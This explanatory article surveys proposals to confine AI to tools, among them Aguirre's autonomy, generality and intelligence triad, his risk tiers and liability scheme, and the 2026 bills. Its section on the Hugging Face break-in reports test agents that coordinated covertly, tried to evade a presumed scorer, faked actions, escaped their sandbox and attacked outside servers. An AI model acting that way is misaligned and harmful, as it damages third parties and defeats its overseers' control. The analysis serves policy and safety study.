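# Proposals to restrict AI development to tools and narrow systems

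## What tool AI is and what the proposals would forbid

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that stays under human control because it lacks, or has only to a limited degree, at least one of three properties: autonomy, generality and high capability. Autonomy is the ability to carry out multi-step tasks, or take consequential actions, without significant human oversight. Generality is the ability to do a wide range of tasks, including ones the system wasn't specifically trained for. High capability, which much of the literature calls intelligence, is competence at cognitive tasks that matches human experts. Several programs published since 2024 would leave companies free to build tools but would forbid or delay AI that has all three properties (the triad). The programs differ in what they would forbid, and some of these differences are hard to see because the programs use the same terms, especially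 "AGI" and "superintelligence".

AlphaFold and coding agents lie far apart on this map. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. A coding agent takes a request such as "repair the payment page" and, on its own, reads and changes the program's files and tests the result.

### Training, inference and computing power

Both systems use neural networks, whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train a network by giving it examples, scoring its output, adjusting the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeating this a huge number of times. For AlphaFold, the score reflects how closely a predicted shape matches one measured in a laboratory. For the language model inside a coding agent, the score at first reflects how well the model predicts the next piece of text, and in later rounds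 of training it reflects how useful the model's answers are and whether it completes tasks.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that predicting text well takes so many different abilities that training a model on this one simple goal produces a surprisingly general system. A narrow system can produce results nobody foresaw, but its scope and behavior stay predictable. For example, AlphaFold may predict a protein shape that surprises a biologist, but it will never draft a contract. With a general model, the range of tasks and the kinds of behavior are also hard to predict.

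A trained model's weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy. Some developers release their weights for anyone to run and alter, a practice known as open weights. People without the file can also train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, which gives the smaller model some of the larger one's abilities. This is called distillation.

A model's training compute is all the computation used to make it. Researchers measure it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication, and they measure computing speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Aguirre estimated that the large language models of early 2025 took about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP to train. By his estimate, if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, they would need around a billion years to do that many.

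Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. The original GPT-4 used about 560 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) for each token (a word or part of a word), so producing text at the speed of human thought, roughly seven tokens a second, took a few times 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Developers then found that more inference could produce better answers. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, probably used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI. A competent person solves such a puzzle in about 10 to 100 seconds, so o3 would have needed around 10²⁰ FLOP/s to match that pace, tens of thousands of times the GPT-4 figure.

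Several of the proposals include a compute cap, a legal limit on training compute or on the speed of inference. Compute appeals to lawmakers as a target because inspectors can count operations and chips, while there is no agreed way to measure intelligence. For a given design, more training compute reliably improves scores on well-defined tests. Its effect on less well-defined abilities is harder to predict, though Aguirre thinks larger models will almost certainly gain new ones. He also concedes that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and better data or algorithms can partly replace it. AlphaFold required a small fraction of the compute used to build a large language model, so a cap aimed at the largest models would not affect it.

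### Answering and acting

AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure and takes no further action. A biologist decides whether to trust the prediction and which experiment to run next. A chatbot that only answers questions is passive in the same sense, though it handles a much wider range of tasks.

An agent pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions. A language model becomes an agent largely through fairly ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, which supplies memory, tools and a loop in which to act. When a user asks a coding agent to repair a payment page, the scaffold passes the request to the model, which replies with a command, such as one to open a file. The scaffold runs the command and returns the result, and the model issues another command. This continues until the tests pass or the agent stops without succeeding. The same weights can also answer questions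 in a chat window, so "tool" describes a whole product and how people use it more than it describes a model.

Chatbots and agents lie on a spectrum, which Aguirre describes as depending on how much a user supervises the system's actions. A coding agent that asks before every change is near the tool end, while one that works overnight with full access to a company's servers is much further from it.

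For some years, AI's unreliability acted as a safeguard, though one that weakens as systems improve. Errors compound over a long task, so a system that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). In March 2025, Aguirre thought that general AI had remained tool-like partly by design, but largely because it was not yet competent enough for anyone to trust it with complex actions.

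AlphaFold is very strong in one property of the triad, capability, and weak in the other two, generality and autonomy. The coding agent gets its generality from the language model and much of its autonomy from the scaffold, so whether it counts as a tool depends on how expert it is and how closely someone watches it. Aguirre lists advanced coding assistants among his examples of tool AI, along with agents that are competent but narrow and controllable. He compares tools to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger, because a chainsaw can badly injure its user but has no inclinations of its own.

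### The programs and where they draw the line

Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. He published a first version of his essay in 2023 and rewrote it in March 2025. He draws the line at systems strong in all three properties of the triad. Their developers would face strict liability, meaning responsibility for harm without proof of fault. Compute caps would also block superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability through a safe harbor by showing that the system is weak, narrow, passive or controllable enough. The developer would show this with a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the risk stays below a stated level.

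ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group, released *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. The plan aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years, first through national laws and then through international institutions. Aguirre describes it as more centralized than his own plan, with all frontier development under a single international body and outright bans instead of graduated restrictions. He would endorse it too, but expects it to need even more political will.

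The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is a single sentence that anyone may sign. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has worked on AI risk for more than two decades, published a draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence. Its main restrictions are limits on how much computing power a training run may use.

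Two bills followed in September 2026. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. It defines superintelligence by the damage a system could do to national security by overcoming the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in developing the most advanced AI. The pause would last until a new federal department had set safety rules, and advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

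### Banning superintelligence, banning AGI, allowing only narrow systems

There are at least three kinds of proposals to restrict AI development to tools and narrow systems, and they would leave quite different products on sale. People who argue about them often treat them as one demand.

A ban on superintelligence alone would still allow very capable general agents, provided they fall short of the law's definition of superintelligence. The Statement and the British bill call for such a ban, and it is the central aim of *A Narrow Path*. In his newspaper-style column *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, insists that the target is not AI in general, which he calls vital for defense, science and the economy. Such a law would allow AlphaFold and, in principle, the coding agent.

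"In principle" is needed because a ban on superintelligence may also restrict the routes to it. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that predates the British bill's introduction, would make it an offence to pursue automated AI research in which systems choose the designs or methods without a person approving each main stage beforehand. A company could let its coding agent fix payment pages, but would break the law if it set the same agent to invent better AI without that approval.

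A ban on AGI (artificial general intelligence) would apply at an earlier stage of development than a ban on superintelligence. The term AGI has no agreed meaning. Aguirre uses it for a system strong in all three parts of the triad, and reserves "full" AGI for one that autonomously does essentially all human cognitive work at or above the level of top experts. He wants to block superintelligence with a hard limit on computation, and AGI with liability and licensing so severe that he expects companies not to build it until they can show that it is safe and controllable. This amounts to a conditional ban on AGI, with the burden of proof on the developer.

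The American bill's title mentions only "superintelligence", but Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the word to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On its face, that covers AGI, and it might even cover ordinary chatbots, since Aguirre wrote in early 2025 that general models had already matched typical people on a wide variety of tasks. By 23 September the sponsors had raised the threshold. Their release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. This still seems to include Aguirre's full AGI, although that largely depends on whether "human" means a typical person or the best expert in each field.

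MIRI's treaty is hard to classify by its wording because it restricts much more than its stated target. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, but its limit on the size of training runs would also stop a large new general model that would not have been superintelligent.

A rule that permitted only narrow systems would allow AlphaFold but forbid the coding agent and even the general chatbot that only answers questions. None of the six programs includes such a rule. Aguirre explicitly welcomes general systems that are passive, as well as general systems of human but not superhuman ability. Casar told reporters that his bill would not pause all AI, and spoke of the medical breakthroughs he hopes for, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A tool-only rule, in the sense of the triad, is therefore looser than a narrow-only rule and stricter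 than a ban on superintelligence.

### What companies already sell

In March 2025 general agents were a novelty. Aguirre mentions OpenAI's Operator and its Deep Research, which researches topics on the internet over many steps, as signs of where the industry was heading. In October 2026 such agents are ordinary commercial products. Programmers have been able to buy coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex since 2025, and the models behind such products keep getting stronger. OpenAI began releasing its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised access within days to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers. Agents are already autonomous enough to cause trouble. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts that in July, agents OpenAI was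 testing escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Customers were not using those agents, but they were the same general kind of system as the commercial products.

A ban on superintelligence would mostly stop things that nobody has yet built, while a tool-only rule would also affect products that people have paid for and built their work around. This difference was easier to overlook when the first of these programs appeared. Under a tool-only rule, a regulator could order a company to withdraw an agent, confine it to one field, or make it wait for human approval before it acts. Aguirre's liability scheme is gentler, since the agent could stay on sale if its maker either carried strict liability or proved that it qualified for a safe harbor. The American proposal is more direct in the worst cases. The new agency described in Sanders and Casar's summary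 would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorized cyberattacks.

Aguirre warned that a system is exceedingly difficult to roll back after deployment, especially once others have the same capability, and he advised governments to stop before that point. General agents as capable as today's have already passed it.

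## The argument for allowing tools and forbidding autonomous general AI

The case for a tool-only rule has four premises. Aguirre argues for all of them, though he doesn't present them as a list.

1. The gravest risks come from AI that is autonomous, general and highly capable at once.
2. Tools can deliver most of the benefits people want from AI.
3. Waiting costs less than a mistake that nobody can undo.
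4. Governments can draw a line between tools and the forbidden systems, and can hold it.

Someone could accept the first premise and still reject the rule, because it would mean giving up much of AI's potential benefit if tools delivered little of it, and would be useless if nobody could enforce it.

### Why the combination matters

Aguirre expects even systems with only two of the three properties to need major efforts to manage, but he argues that people keep some control over a system while it lacks one of them. An auction bot, for instance, acts alone but only places bids. A system with all three properties could do the work of a person or a whole organization, and could also get around the people supervising it.

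His November 2025 essay *Control Inversion* gives his fullest account of why control would fail. He defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He expects people to lose this control over a superintelligence, partly because they would be competing for it with a system that is faster and better at strategy.

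Aguirre argues that even perfect loyalty wouldn't solve the problem. He compares the owner of such a system to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed, so that a year of business passes in about a week for the executive. Even staff who are willing to obey have to make nearly every decision before they can ask. Competition makes this worse, because companies and countries in a race have strong reasons to delegate more and few to slow down for safeguards. Aguirre concludes that whoever built superintelligence first would not control it for long, if at all. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 435* (2025) that the essay gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety.

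The argument is about superintelligence, and only part of it applies to the human-level AGI that the triad also covers. An AGI no cleverer than its supervisors wouldn't necessarily outwit them, but it would still work faster than they do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that people struggle to oversee agents of any kind that work at superhuman speed and scale, and that an emergency stop or a rollback may not help after an irreversible action. Aguirre allows that a controllable superintelligence might be possible in theory, if developers built it from formally verified parts (those with mathematical proofs of how they behave) and expanded its abilities gradually. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current practice.

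Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, disagrees about where the danger lies. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the fundamental problem is the power superintelligence would confer, including easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not the system ever escapes control. If he is right, a passive system that answers every question could be as dangerous as an agent. Aguirre's compute caps would also block a passive superintelligence, but the triad alone doesn't explain why it should be blocked.

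### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented case of autonomous AI escaping its limits happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agent proves success by retrieving hidden data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment without direct internet access. It ran the models without the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

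Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research to study what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages that the sandboxes shared. The agent created folders and used the messages as their names. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory.

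Within hours the agents had worked out how to compute the flags directly. In their recorded reasoning, however, they assumed that an automatic scorer would check the log of their actions and reject any flag obtained that way. They organized large projects to get around this check, which OpenAI had never implemented. One coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, and some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but would give the others information.

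On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal private data and then run the agents' code. About 700 agents took part, and they ran code on 41 of the company's production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after it ended. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved.

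OpenAI's report describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR's concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI didn't know it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's later reading of the agents' reasoning supports the employee's statement but not the claim that the AI didn't know it was hacking, since agents recognized that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway.

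The most useful finding for the first premise is that nobody had given the agents a harmful goal. They had an ordinary assignment, a lot of time and no one watching closely. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they could reason for longer. It also traced some of the behavior to training, where agents had earned rewards for solving tasks by unauthorized means, such as breaking into where a reference answer was stored. The rate of such probing rose over one of the training runs behind the main model.

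The incident also bears on a rival proposal, which is to restrict AI systems' control over critical infrastructure instead of their intelligence. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that the imminent danger comes from how much of this control a system has. OpenAI had restricted its agents' access, but they obtained more by finding flaws that nobody knew about. The paper concedes that its measures can't stop an agent that gets past them and acts before anyone responds. Still, better restrictions might well have worked in this case, because the agents did most of their communicating through a single package store that didn't keep its users' activity separate, and it was also their main route to the internet.

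People also made mistakes. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were already using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory, so it took the system offline and repaired it. It restarted the cyber tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. A developer with the same models would have prevented the July attack by stopping the test in June.

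During the incident, OpenAI had only some of Aguirre's five abilities. It could not keep the agents within limits, and it could only partly understand them. They reasoned in readable text, but about 7% of the records METR examined contained faked actions, though as far as METR could tell the agents faked them only in small tests. Staff could have overridden the agents but didn't do so in time. OpenAI did manage to shut them down. It blocked the test the same day it linked its agents to the attack, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the main model. The incident is therefore good evidence that autonomous agents can do serious damage before anyone intervenes, but it does little to show that people can't stop them at all.

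The OpenAI case also provides little evidence about commercial products. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the software and instructions used in its coding product cut the models' tendency to compromise outside systems to under 1% of the original rate. METR did not assess that figure, or study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. However, according to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies.

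The incident also cannot show that all three properties were necessary. The agents were general models with strong hacking skills and a lot of freedom, and nobody ran the same test with a narrow system. A narrow but expert hacking agent would fall outside the triad, yet it might also have broken into Hugging Face.

### How much tools can deliver

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre estimates that without AGI "we may lose surprisingly little". One reason is that people have barely begun to use existing systems. He cites a guess by Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, that models of GPT-4's size, with further refinement, could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth.

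The other reason is that some of the most capable systems are narrow and took little computation to train. Aguirre's example is AlphaFold, which took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. If GPT-4 required roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a common outside estimate, AlphaFold required about 2 × 10²⁰. Many designs are possible between a narrow system like AlphaFold and a general one like GPT-4. A developer could spend half its computation on general training and half on a narrow set of skills, or could combine several limited systems so that people can follow the information they exchange.

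AlphaFold is a favorable example, however. Its developers had a precise question, a clear way to score answers and well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Few problems are so well defined and have so much data. Aguirre himself mentions that driving seemed like a narrow task, but self-driving cars turned out to need broad knowledge of the world to be reliable enough.

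The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen made the classic case against relying on tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). His economic argument is that a person has to read, judge and act on each recommendation a tool makes, and as the AI improves, that person accounts for a larger share of the delay and errors. If a coding system takes one minute to make a change and a reviewer takes five to check it, removing the reviewer makes the work six times faster. A company that keeps the reviewer will lose business to one that doesn't.

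Branwen's argument about learning applies even where speed doesn't matter. Learning well involves choosing which examples to study, which experiment to run next, and how long to think about a hard case. A system that makes these choices for itself gets more out of the same data and computation than one that takes whatever people give it. An agent should therefore become better than a tool even at the tool's own job, such as making predictions.

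AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, fits this pattern. The agent repeatedly writes a program, runs it, scores the result and writes a better version, without a person approving each attempt. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that follows from a 1969 result. Google said that a job-scheduling rule AlphaEvolve discovered recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

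The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is a more mixed example. Three people had six days on site to study about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read them, with about $400,000 in computing credits. METR judged the job would have been completely infeasible in that time without the agents. But the agents made errors that went unnoticed for a while, and METR thought a competent human with enough time would have written more useful and better calibrated analyses.

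Neither example compares an agent with an expert using the same model as an assistant, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from autonomy. But both suggest that some work involves too many steps for a person to approve each one.

A defender of tools can accept most of this. AlphaEvolve works on problems that people choose and acts only on programs it can test. It is therefore autonomous but not very general, and the triad would probably allow it. The choices in Branwen's learning argument can also take place inside a training system with no access to the outside world, although OpenAI's experience shows how hard it is to seal one.

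His economic argument is harder to answer, because it predicts that companies will keep pushing for general agents even if tools are good enough for everyone else. Aguirre replies that what profits a company may not benefit the public. He cites modeling by the economist Anton Korinek and colleagues, in which automating parts of jobs raises both productivity and wages up to a point. After that, productivity keeps rising, but wages collapse because AI replaces people entirely. On this view, society would do best to stop at tools, and would need a law to do so because competition would push companies further.

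### Waiting and the cost of a mistake

Aguirre admits that curing diseases will take longer without AGI, and he considers this a real drawback. But he argues that waiting unnecessarily would be a less serious mistake than rushing. Almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits of a safe AGI later, while humanity might not get a second chance if it built one it couldn't control.

"Almost everyone" leaves out the people who die in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of those alive. Even if AGI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, getting it a year earlier would be justified only if rushing raised the chance that AI kills everyone by less than 0.75 percentage points. This calculation includes only people now living. The threshold would be lower if tools saved some of the people who would otherwise die, or if future generations were counted.

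The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much risk a year of waiting removes. Someone who expects researchers to use the time to learn how to control AGI should accept a delay, but not someone who thinks the risk is tiny or that researchers would learn nothing from waiting. A long delay needs far more justification than a short one.

Waiting also removes risk only if everyone does it. If one country stops and a rival carries on, the world still faces the danger, and the country that stopped may have given up its influence over what gets built. Aguirre responds with the conclusion of *Control Inversion* that the rival would gain nothing lasting, because it couldn't control what it had built. But a government that believes the winner would stay in control has a strong reason to race. The third premise therefore depends heavily on the first, and on agreements that also bind rivals.

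### Drawing the line

The fourth premise is that regulators can recognize a forbidden system, preferably before its developer finishes it, and can stop developers and users from turning permitted tools into forbidden systems. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre concedes that this is harder than it would be if the three properties were separate. He notes that pushing any one of them very far tends to raise the others, and that an extremely capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. To resist this, he suggests training models to be weak at planning, or building systems that only answer questions and avoid any question that asks for a course of action.

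## Grading systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre proposes that a regulator count how many of three properties a system is strong in: autonomy, generality and intelligence. The higher the count, the more the system's developer would have to prove. He uses the count first in a liability rule and later in a set of licensing tiers, and the two can treat the same product differently.

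### What counts as strong

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define each property and give examples on both sides of the line.

- Strong autonomy means that a system performs many-step tasks or takes complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or that someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving vehicles, robots and financial trading bots have it. GPT-4 and image classifiers (programs that label pictures) don't.
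- Strong generality means a wide scope, success at tasks for which nobody deliberately trained the model, and a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has it, and so does MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. AlphaFold, self-driving vehicles and image generators don't.
- Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the model does best. A general model has to match them across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and o3 qualify, but GPT-4 and Siri don't.

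Narrow systems can easily meet the third definition, because developers usually build them to do one thing well. A chess app that beats grandmasters is strong in intelligence. For narrow AI, then, this grade reflects how well a product works more than how dangerous it is. MuZero is also a strange example of generality. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so the training method is general but each copy plays only one game. Aguirre leaves it to groups of companies, working with non-profits and government agencies, to turn his descriptions into standards that a regulator could measure.

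### The five tiers

The risk tiers run from RT-0 to RT-4. For the first four, the number is simply how many of the properties are strong.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; may include a safety case that national authorities approve |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | A safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorized level, plus independent safety audits; approval by national authorities wherever people can use the model |
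| RT-3 | Strong in all three | The national authority's approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing a bounded risk of major harm, plus cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use |
| RT-4 | Above the cap on training compute or on inference speed | A ban, until countries agree to lift the cap | The same ban |

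The RT-2 audits include red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, with and without access to its internals. RT-4 is the only outright prohibition, and it depends on computing power (10²⁷ FLOP for training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s for inference).

A stricter version of the same table appeared a month earlier in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). It required audits for every RT-1 system and a numerical limit on risk for RT-2. For RT-3 it required a mathematical proof that people could control the system, including that it would never resist being turned off. Aguirre replaced the proof with a safety case. Programmers can currently prove such properties only for quite short programs, so the earlier version would have banned AGI in practice. Aguirre's version gives developers some chance of approval but relies more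 on reviewers' judgment. Aguirre still wants any guarantee to include a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as in other industries where failures kill people.

### Liability first, licensing later

Aguirre would have legislators declare it "abnormally dangerous" to build or run systems strong in all three properties, which would make liability strict. Courts already apply strict liability to people who keep wild animals. Aguirre's main precedent is the transport of very hazardous materials, such as explosives, gasoline and radioactive waste.

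Liability would also be joint and several. Suppose one company trains a model, a second hosts it and a third builds an agent around it. A victim could recover full damages from any of the three, and the companies would have to divide the bill among themselves. Aguirre wants this because it is hard to assign blame when several companies built a system and none of them fully understands it. End users would not be liable under this rule.

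Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre thinks fines alone would be too small to matter to these companies. He expects companies to hold off building AGI because their leaders would be at risk, but his rule exposes leaders to less risk than this implies, because strict liability applies only to the company. An executive who took reasonable care would not be personally liable, even if the system caused a disaster.

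A developer could return to fault-based liability through any one of five safe harbors:

- The system is small. Its training compute and inference speed are below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, so no higher than 10²⁶ FLOP and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
- It is weak, meaning roughly below expert level at the tasks it is intended for.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks for which the developer specifically designed and trained it.
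- It is passive, so that even after modest modification it can do very little without direct human involvement.
- It is controllable. The developer has either proved that it is safe or produced a risk analysis showing negligible expected harm.

The first safe harbor requires only credible estimates of compute, while the others require a safety case approved by an agency or an auditor it has credentialed. A system that is strong in all three properties but took little compute to train would therefore escape strict liability on the basis of two compute estimates. Aguirre closes one loophole by counting the larger model's training compute toward a distilled model's total. But as training becomes more efficient, more powerful systems will fit under the threshold unless regulators lower it.

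The law would also let a judge order a company to stop training or running a system that endangers the public.

Aguirre puts liability first because he doubts that licensing would arrive in time. By his count, the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to law in force, and he expects companies to fight any regulator with real power. Developers are already liable for damage they cause, so legislators could raise the standard for the most dangerous systems without first writing detailed technical rules. Once licensing existed, complying with it would become the safe harbor, and weak, narrow or passive systems would get lighter licensing rules. He sees liability as a stopgap and in the long run wants regulators comparable to those for aviation and medicines, because he doesn't think liability is the right way to prevent large-scale risk to the public.

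### Four systems, step by step

AlphaFold is easy to classify because it is strong only in intelligence, which puts it in RT-1. Google DeepMind would not have had to file anything before training it, but might have needed a safety case before releasing it, depending on what people could do with it. The safe harbors for narrow, passive and small systems would all apply. AlphaFold counts as small because its training compute was about 1/500,000 of the highest threshold that Aguirre's rule allows.

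Aguirre lists self-driving cars as strong in autonomy and weak in generality, but his examples for intelligence don't include them. By his definition, a car is strong in intelligence if it matches an expert driver. A car that drives like a good professional would then be in tier RT-2, and its maker would have to register before training and pass independent audits before release. A car that drives like an average commuter would be in RT-1 and might need neither. This seems backwards, because better driving mostly means fewer people hurt. The tier might matter little in practice, since Aguirre expects cars to stay under the substantial regulation they already face. He clearly classes a self-driving car as narrow for liability purposes, so its maker would not face the stricter liability rule.

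A capable chat assistant without tools is passive but general, and a leading model of 2026 would be at least as expert as o3, which Aguirre counts as strong in intelligence. Its strength in both generality and intelligence puts it in RT-2. The Future of Life Institute also placed o3 in RT-2, and put GPT-3 in RT-1 because it was general but inaccurate and reasoned poorly. Before releasing the assistant, its developer would need an approved safety case and independent audits. The developer would claim the safe harbor for passive systems to avoid strict liability.

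The chat assistant's tier is disputable because Aguirre's definition of autonomy includes systems that someone could easily make autonomous, a clause missing from the Institute's February version. If a developer also sells the same model inside an agent, the assistant arguably belongs in RT-3 and may lose the passive harbor. The clause could move most leading chatbots up a tier.

A 2026 coding agent runs on a general model that is probably at least as expert as o3. If a company leaves it to work overnight, it is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, and belongs in RT-3, or in RT-4 if its model exceeded a compute cap. Its developer would need approval before training, and a bounded-risk safety case and a kill switch before release. Strict liability would apply by default.

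The developer would have a weak case for calling the agent narrow. Customers buy it for programming, but the same model can do many other jobs that involve running commands on a computer. The developer has a better argument about autonomy, because an agent that asks a person to approve every change arguably has significant human oversight, which would put it in RT-2. But coding agents often let the customer choose how much to approve. The same agent could be RT-2 at one company and RT-3 at another because an employee changed a setting, although the clause about easy modification suggests RT-3 for both. Because strict liability falls on developers and hosts, the developer would be liable for its customer's choice. A cautious developer might respond by removing the setting, which would make the agent more of a tool.

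Otherwise the developer would have to show that the agent is controllable. OpenAI's preliminary figure for how much its coding product reduces attacks on outside systems is useful evidence, but it is a relative rate, not a probability of harm. A safety case would also need the baseline attack rate and an estimate of how much damage each attempt could do.

### Problems with counting properties

Aguirre concedes that pushing one property tends to raise the others. This is a problem because RT-2 and RT-3 both impose duties before training, when there is no system to grade. A developer planning a passive general model would only have to register. If the finished model turned out to be good at long tasks and easy to make autonomous, the developer should have had approval before training it. Aguirre notes that GPT-4 developed many abilities its trainers neither predicted nor intended. A regulator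 could treat every large general training run as RT-3 from the start, but the scheme would then be much stricter than the table suggests.

Yes-or-no grades also lose information. A system could be slightly below expert level, have a fairly wide scope and work with occasional human checks. If a regulator judged it weak in all three properties, it would be in RT-0 and its developer would have no duties, while a chess app would be in RT-1. Aguirre describes his categories as points on continuous spectra, but his tiers divide those spectra at thresholds, which would give developers a reason to design products that fall just below them.

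The scheme has more trouble with biology. A narrow, passive system with expert knowledge of virology would be RT-1, even if it could help someone make a pandemic virus, while a mediocre general assistant that books flights on its own would be RT-2. Aguirre answers in a footnote that some especially risky uses should bring more scrutiny, and that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

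This is a sensible answer, but it adds a second criterion, the danger of the subject, that isn't part of the triad. Someone would have to decide which subjects are dangerous enough to qualify and keep the list up to date. The footnote also changes only the tiers. Under the liability rule, the virology system would still qualify for the narrow and passive safe harbors, so its developer would face only fault-based claims. The triad works much better for judging the risk of losing control of AI than the risk from a tool that remains fully under the control of someone who wants to do harm.

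### Harms too large to pay for

Liability can deter a company only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. Strict liability doesn't close this gap. Joint and several liability narrows it by also holding partners with more assets liable, and the threat of prison may deter an executive whose company is nearly bankrupt. If people lost control of AI for good, there might be no court left to hear a claim. Court orders are probably the most important part of the liability scheme for these cases, because they can stop the work before anyone is hurt.

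Compulsory insurance, which Aguirre's liability appendix doesn't include, could help with moderately large harms. Insurers could inspect developers and charge the riskier ones more, so developers would bear some of the cost before an accident. But insurers have no history of AI catastrophes from which to set a price, and they couldn't pay a trillion-dollar claim. American nuclear power raised a similar problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, plant operators buy private insurance and share the cost of a large accident up to a cap. That arrangement suits an industry the government wants to keep. If the law required insurance for AGI and insurers refused to provide it, nobody could legally build AGI, which is close to the result Aguirre hopes for.

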